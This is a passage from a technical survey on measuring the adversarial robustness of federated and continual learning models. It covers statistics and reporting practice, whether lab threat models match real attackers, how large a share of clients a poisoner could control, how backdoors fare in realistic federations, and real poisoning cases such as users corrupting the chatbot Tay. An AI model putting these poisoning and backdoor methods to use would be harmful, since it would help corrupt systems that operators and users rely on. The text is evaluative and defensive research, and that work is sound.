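Here $\delta_i^{(k)}$ is the change that attack $k$ makes to input $i$. Averaging over inputs is reasonable because the test set represents the inputs the model will receive, but averaging over attacks wrongly assumes that the attacker picks a method at random. Weak attacks also inflate the mean. Adding a third attack that never works would raise it from 55% to 70%, while the combined result would stay at 30%.

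In their main comparison of federated training methods, Zhang and colleagues averaged robust accuracy over FGSM, MIM, PGD and CW, an attack that works on the logits. Their results for each attack show how far this average can exceed worst-case accuracy. With TRADES on non-IID FMNIST, accuracy was 56.53% under FGSM, 44.01% under both MIM and PGD, and 31.80% under CW. The mean is 44.09%, but the model's worst-case accuracy is at most 31.80%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, was 39.61%, so AutoAttack missed some images that CW broke.

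Averaging accuracy over attacks can also change which defence ranks higher. On the same dataset, plain adversarial training had a higher mean accuracy over the four attacks than ALP, another variant (55.3% to 54.3%). Under AutoAttack, which gave the lowest accuracy for both models, ALP was ahead, 51.04% to 49.88%.

More recent papers, including those by Hossain and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, usually give each attack its own column. This lets readers find the lowest accuracy, which isn't always AutoAttack's. On the most skewed SVHN data, Hossain and colleagues' method FAML leads CalFAT by 8.6 points under AutoAttack, but by only 5.0 under CW, which gave the lowest accuracy for both. On CIFAR-10, using each method's lowest accuracy instead of its AutoAttack result increases FAML's lead from 0.9 points to 3.0, because CW lowered CalFAT's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, but not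 FAML's. Accuracy against all the attacks combined could be lower still, and calculating it requires the predictions for each image.

### Random seeds and confidence intervals

A measured accuracy varies for two main reasons. A different test set would give a slightly different result, and so would training the model again from a different random seed. For the first source of variation, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

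$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 17%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.7 points with 10,000 images and ±3.3 points with 500. A tester who runs AutoAttack on a small sample to save time should report this interval. In a federated test, images from the same client tend to be alike, so the tester should compute the interval by resampling whole clients rather than individual images.

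The interval above doesn't cover variation between training runs. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average is about ±2.5 standard deviations, because three results provide little information about the spread. Mi and colleagues used three seeds. For adversarial training with the replay method DER++ and 200 examples, they report a clean accuracy of 45.43% with a spread of 3.28 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 54%.

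Small gains can fall within the variation between runs. Adding Mi and colleagues' method to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 17.86% to 18.40%. The standard deviation of the 17.86% figure was 0.29 points. If the other figure varied as much, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.54 ± 0.66 points, so there may have been no gain. The 7.5-point rise in clean accuracy is much larger than the variation between runs.

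Their main comparison of defences leaves out the spread, as do the results tables in Hossain and colleagues' paper and the 2023 federated study. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports the spread for models trained once on pooled data, giving clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, each as a mean and standard deviation over three runs.

Changing the training seed should also change whatever else is random in the experiment, such as the order of tasks or the division of data among clients. But if the attack itself is random, as when PGD starts from five random points, the tester should keep the most damaging result for each image instead of averaging the five, because a real attacker can also try more than once.

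### Tuning and matched comparisons

Most defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of a parameter, also called $\beta$, for DBFAT. On FMNIST, a value of 4 gave 81.73% clean accuracy and 37.36% robust accuracy, and a value of 2 gave 75.59% and 47.83%. Either could be the right choice, but a value of 1 gave 65.43% and 42.33%, which is worse on both measures than a value of 2.

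They chose $\beta$ using the average over the same four attacks that they used to compare defences, which can inflate the final result. If five settings all have a true robust accuracy of 40% and each measurement has a standard error of one point, the highest of the five measurements will average about 41.2%. Tuning may also favour settings that happen to weaken these attacks without making the model more robust.

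The tester should use validation images that don't appear in the final test to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The final test should include at least one strong attack that wasn't used in tuning. For a continual learner, the validation images should come only from tasks available when the choice is made, because an operator wouldn't yet have data from later tasks.

Evaluators should also put the same effort into tuning each defence. Suppose defence A reaches 80% clean and 45% robust accuracy, and defence B reaches 84% and 42%. Neither is clearly better. If a different setting moves A to 84% and 39%, B is the better choice for an operator who needs 84% clean accuracy. The most informative approach is to run each defence at several settings and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

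Mi and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind. Three of their learners with 200 stored examples finished with similar clean accuracies, between 33.6% and 35.7%, which makes their differences under attack easier to interpret. Under PGD, accuracy was 15.14% for FAT (a gentler form of adversarial training), 16.82% for X-DER with adversarial training, and 18.40% for plain replay with both adversarial training and the paper's own method.

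Stopping the more accurate model's training early is a poor way to match two models' clean accuracy, because it can reverse the result that full training would give. Li, Gao and Wang showed this in their comparison of federated and central training.

Reports must also summarize clean and adversarial results in the same way. In their study of attacks designed to survive updates, Liu and colleagues report both clean accuracy and attack success rate as averages over the models from all ten stages. This average clean accuracy isn't comparable with final average accuracy. A learner that scores 90%, 70% and 50% after three stages averages 70% but finishes at 50%.

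### A sample table and what to report

The table shows results for a hypothetical class-incremental learner with ten classes split across five tasks. The attack budget is 8/255 per pixel, and the test set has 10,000 images. Each figure with a ± is a mean and standard deviation over five training runs, in percent. "Combined" counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both PGD and AutoAttack. The last column gives clean and combined accuracy on the weakest task after the final update.

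| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Combined | Attack success rate | Weakest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same label | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Ordinary | 70.2 ± 1.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 | 48 / 0 |
| Adversarial | 52.4 ± 0.9 | 24.6 ± 0.5 | 23.1 ± 0.5 | 22.8 ± 0.5 | 56.5 | 31 / 6 |
| New defence, tuned on validation data | 55.0 ± 1.2 | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 25.6 ± 0.6 | 25.2 ± 0.6 | 54.2 | 36 / 9 |
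| New defence, matched clean accuracy | 52.6 ± 1.0 | 28.0 ± 0.6 | 26.8 ± 0.6 | 26.5 ± 0.6 | 49.6 | 33 / 10 |

The tuned defence beats adversarial training by 2.6 points on clean images and 2.4 points under attack, and both gains are larger than chance would explain. Its robust accuracy on its weakest task is still only 9%. A federated version of the table would replace the last column with the average for the weakest tenth of clients.

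A report on any model should include at least:

- the threat model, with the perturbation budget and the scale of the pixel values
- clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack and combined accuracy, all on the same images
- the same figures for ordinary training and for a constant classifier
- the definition of any attack success rate, including which inputs it leaves out
- the settings of each attack, and the results of the checks that it works
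- the number of test images and training runs, with the spread between runs
- how the tester chose the defence's settings, and on which data

For a continual learner, the report should add:

- the setting, the order of the tasks and the size of the replay buffer
- clean and combined accuracy for every task after every update, from fresh attacks
- final average accuracy and forgetting, for both clean and attacked images
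- results for attacks made on earlier versions
- for poisoning tests, results after each later task beside those of an unpoisoned run

For a federated model, it should add:

- the number of clients, how many take part in each round and how their data differ
- the aggregation rule, the number of training rounds and which model each client uses
- clean and combined accuracy for every client, or at least for the weakest tenth
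- for poisoning tests, the share of malicious clients and all four runs with and without the attack and the defence

A federated continual learner needs both sets of additions, with results for each client after every update.

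## Whether the scores predict resistance to real attacks

A robust accuracy of 40% describes one model under one attack with one perturbation budget. It predicts how the model will hold up in use only if real attackers make changes like the tested ones, have the access the test assumed, and face the same model that was tested. There is reason to doubt each condition.

### Whether real attackers make small changes

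In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice. Yet well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only within a small budget. Researchers still use these rules. Kim and Lee (2025) and Xiong and colleagues (2026) both limited the change to each pixel to 8/255.

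Real attackers often have far more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Spammers design images from scratch to get past a filter, so there is no original image to measure changes against.

Being able to choose which input to alter helps an attacker even when the changes are small. Suppose a marketplace classifier has a robust accuracy of 60% on photographs of banned goods, so an attack succeeds on 40% of them. A seller who takes ten photographs of the same item needs only one to get through. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. Photographs of one item are alike, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be well above 40%.

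The perturbation budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but if the picture consists of one-pixel black and white stripes, the shift changes every pixel by the full brightness range, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. A model that resists one kind of change may also not resist another. Dai and colleagues' model, for example, withstood most attacks limited by Euclidean distance but hardly any that slightly warped the images.

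Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker would attack the model at all. Many papers use the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car's designers already have to handle missing signs, since some blow over in the wind. A classifier that resists tiny changes but recognises fewer ordinary signs is therefore not obviously safer.

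### Attackers who don't compute gradients

A second criticism concerns how attackers find their inputs. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that because real attackers use simple tactics, security teams have not prioritised defences against adversarial inputs. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

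Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that have been around for decades.

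This sample could have missed the most successful attacks. If an attacker had used gradients to move a page well past the decision boundary, the detector would have confidently classified it as harmless, so it would not have been among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Their study of a 2021 contest shows why attackers might prefer simpler methods. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the method that took 608 queries, although most researchers would rate it as less effective.

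Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in network traffic. It says that outsiders can't read a detector's gradients, that detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and that an attacker can't change each traffic feature freely because the features depend on one another. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real gradient attacks, so it doesn't add a new search for incidents.

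### What a worst-case test can bound

The case for gradient attacks is that a worst-case test is meant to show the most any attacker could do, including unknown ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. They examined nine defences from a single conference and broke seven.

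On this view, the gradient is an efficient way for the tester to search for adversarial inputs. An attacker without gradients may find the same inputs by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers such an attacker, who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. Testers therefore needn't avoid gradients just because criminals don't compute them.

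The argument holds only under certain conditions. Let $A_{\text{real}}$ be the model's accuracy against a real attacker on the test inputs. If the attacker has to start from those inputs and stay within the tested perturbation set, then

$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{real}}$$

But the tester usually measures $A_{\text{robust}}$, which could be higher or lower than $A_{\text{real}}$. Suppose some permitted change would fool the model on 700 of 1,000 images. The tester's attack finds such a change for 600, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 40%. A real attacker with a better method finds one for 650, which lowers accuracy to 35%. Only a certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy against all permitted changes.

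Even a certificate gives no guarantee against changes outside the tested set. For example, a proof that no pixel change of up to 8/255 alters the model's answer doesn't cover cropping, warping or a different photograph. Testers should therefore also try the crude changes a real attacker could make and, where the real system allows it, let the simulated attacker choose the best of several starting points.

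A low score is also a limited predictor of real attacks, because it proves that some inputs fool the model but not that anyone will find it worthwhile to look for them. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. An operator could reasonably choose such a defence if full robustness would reduce clean accuracy too much, provided the report also gives the white-box score.

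### Whether the access and the model match

White-box access is more realistic in federated learning than in many other systems because participants receive the model. Xiong and colleagues point out that a single client can carry out an evasion attack no matter how many other clients there are, even after leaving the federation. Limiting how many clients an attacker can control therefore doesn't protect against evasion.

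The participant's copy may still differ from the victim's. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that in production systems the model a phone is training differs from the one it uses to make predictions. They conclude that an attacker can't learn about the model in training by querying the one that makes predictions. By the same reasoning, an attack computed on the weights from a training round is only a transfer attack on the released model. The tester should attack the released model directly and also try inputs made on the training version.

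Attacks made on earlier versions of a continual learner often still work after an update, so its operator can't assume that updates will protect it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), however, argues that detectors that keep changing are especially hard to attack.

A deployed model is also usually part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attack has to pass every layer to succeed, and the attacker gets little feedback because the system doesn't respond immediately.

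Suppose 30% of an attacker's messages would pass each of three layers. Only 2.7% would pass all three if the layers make independent mistakes, but 30% would if every layer misses the same messages. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these cases, so the tester should send the altered messages through the whole system.

Other parts of the system can also be easier to attack than the model. If an attacker can replace the model file on the server, for example, the original model's robust accuracy no longer matters. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and the security company Trend Micro reports that attackers increasingly target the infrastructure that supports AI models.

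### How many clients an attacker could control

Poisoning tests often give the attacker control of a large share of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found shares of up to 25% in the literature on attacks and up to 50% in the literature on defences. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

They propose much lower limits for cross-device learning. An attacker who only poisons data might control up to about 0.1% of clients, and one who sends arbitrary updates might control up to about 0.01%. The first limit is higher because poisoning data doesn't require breaking into the phones' software. For the keyboard, these limits are a million and 100,000 phones. The hypothetical keyboard attacker in the section on threat models controlled 1,000 of 10 million phones, or 0.01%.

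The main argument for these limits is cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, so 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost $6.25 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hacked phones, but would have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone able to do this could probably make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach far more phones, but would probably control the server too, which is a different threat.

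These figures come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from observed attacks. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) studies an attacker who adds fake clients instead of taking over real ones. Its opening experiment uses one fake client for every five genuine ones. If a fake client costs much less than $25, the limits could be far too low. An operator needs to know how hard it is to register a fake client before relying on the limits.

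Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks at their proposed limits against a server that only averages the updates. The table shows the global model's accuracy in percent. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

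They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That conclusion fits their results for poisoned data better than their results for arbitrary updates. Arbitrary updates from one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. They also argue that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service, because a competitor could benefit.

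The loss was strikingly large given how rarely the attackers took part. With 50 clients per round, an attacker controlling 0.01% of clients contributes an average of one update every 200 rounds, but a plain mean doesn't limit that update's size. By contrast, Khan and colleagues measured no loss on their StackOverflow task when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious, so a small share of malicious clients doesn't by itself show that a system is safe.

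Simple defences such as norm bounding helped a great deal. In norm bounding, the server shrinks any update whose length exceeds a limit. If the limit is 2 and a client sends an update of length 10, the server multiplies every value in it by 0.2. With robust aggregation rules like this one, attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. An operator should still repeat the test with an attack designed around the chosen rule, as the section on testing malicious clients explained.

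The limits don't apply to a federation of ten hospitals, where one compromised hospital is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards lower the chance of an attack but don't reduce the damage a successful one could do.

Tests in which 20% of clients are malicious are still useful for comparing defences under stress. To predict how well a phone app would resist real attacks, researchers also need to run the tests with a share of malicious clients that the app's operator can justify.

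### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (March 2026) tested how well backdoors work in more realistic federations. They first compared 14 federated learning platforms. Most relied on simple averaging, and only three listed any robust aggregation rule, so tests with simple averaging are relevant to many real systems.

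The experiments simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and the server used federated averaging without a defence. The malicious clients couldn't see the honest clients' updates. The experiments covered two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of hospital and shopping records, with 2,000 rounds of training for images and 500 for the others.

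Each attack ran under two conditions. In the ideal condition, clients had IID data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical condition, client data came from a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.9, some clients did less training than others, and some updates failed to reach the server. FEMNIST kept its original division by writer in both.

Several backdoors worked almost every time on many datasets under ideal conditions, but results under practical conditions depended much more on the attack and the data. EdgeCase, an attack that targets unusual inputs, stayed effective on the Texas100 hospital records, while three other attacks did much worse. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10 and the two text datasets. Raising the share of malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger.

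Chen and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's effectiveness, its stability, and its damage to accuracy on ordinary inputs together. They measure effectiveness as the average attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds, and stability as how much that rate varies between those rounds. Damage to ordinary accuracy could reveal the attack. At one share of malicious clients, a backdoor whose trigger was divided among several clients reached a high success rate on the Purchase100 shopping records, but ordinary accuracy collapsed.

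The last round alone can mislead. Suppose a backdoor's success rate in five late rounds is 20%, 90%, 30%, 85% and 95%. The final rate is 95%, but the average is 64% and the standard deviation is 32 points. An unstable backdoor can still be dangerous, because the operator might release the model after a round when the rate is high. The report should therefore also give the highest rate among the models the operator might release.

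Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk of poisoning, but their evidence is narrower. As they describe the setup, the two conditions differ only in the clients' data, computing power and connections. So the comparison can't show how much protection comes from random selection or from having few malicious clients, although they cite both as explanations. They also plot the success rates without listing the values, omit their results for untargeted attacks, and don't give every attack's settings.

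Some of their assumptions also favor the attacker. Their smallest share of malicious clients, 1%, is ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for poisoned data and 100 times the limit for arbitrary updates. A single malicious client would take part about 200 times in 2,000 rounds, whereas a real phone may take part once or never.

Other assumptions favour the defender. Chen and colleagues argue that continuous attacks are unrealistic, calculating that a client has a $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. That is correct for one client, but if ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one takes part in a given round is 67%, and the chance that this happens five times in a row is about 13%.

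They also exclude attackers who multiply their updates, because multiplying them noticeably reduced accuracy in their experiments. But the clients described earlier that removed adversarial training also multiplied their updates, and they raised clean accuracy on three of four datasets. A test should exclude multiplied updates only if the server limits the size of updates.

### Attacks on deployed systems that learn from users

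The section on threat models mentioned attacks on three systems that kept learning after release: the chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* is a copy of a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to this record, users of the website 4chan coordinated to send Tay abusive messages, and Tay then began to produce similar language.

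Researchers at the security company McAfee discovered the VirusTotal case when they noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the attacker as unknown.

| System | What the attackers did | Test that matches the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Sent coordinated abusive messages | Let the chatbot learn with and without a group of abusive users, and count offensive replies |
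| Gmail's spam filter | Sent millions of misleading emails | Train the filter with and without those emails, and compare the spam it misses |
| VirusTotal | Submitted many similar ransomware samples | Update the detector with and without the samples, with labels the attacker can't choose |

A standard robust accuracy test would have missed all of these attacks, because the attackers changed what the systems learned instead of making small changes to a test input. A poisoning test could have caught them, but only if the testers had anticipated the attackers' goal. Tay had no single correct reply to each message, so a test of average accuracy might have missed the abuse.

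None of the three attacks required the model's weights. They also avoided most of the costs that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, since anyone with an account could send Tay a message. The researchers' limits on compromised phones therefore don't apply to a continual learner that trains on public messages or uploads.

MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million from an attack on a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. That figure doesn't show whether a test with small pixel changes would have predicted the attack. In 2025, Trend Micro added a case to ATLAS about poisoning an AI model hosted in the cloud. The company describes the case both as based on a real-world attack and as its own researchers' discovery, so it's unclear whether criminals carried it out.

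No attack on a deployed federated system appears to have been publicly reported. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. The server can't inspect the clients' data, and a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. Even an untargeted attack may be hard to recognise. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

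Companies also have little reason to publicise the attacks they do find. If each attack had a 5% chance of being detected and made public, there would still be a 60% chance that none became known after ten attacks.
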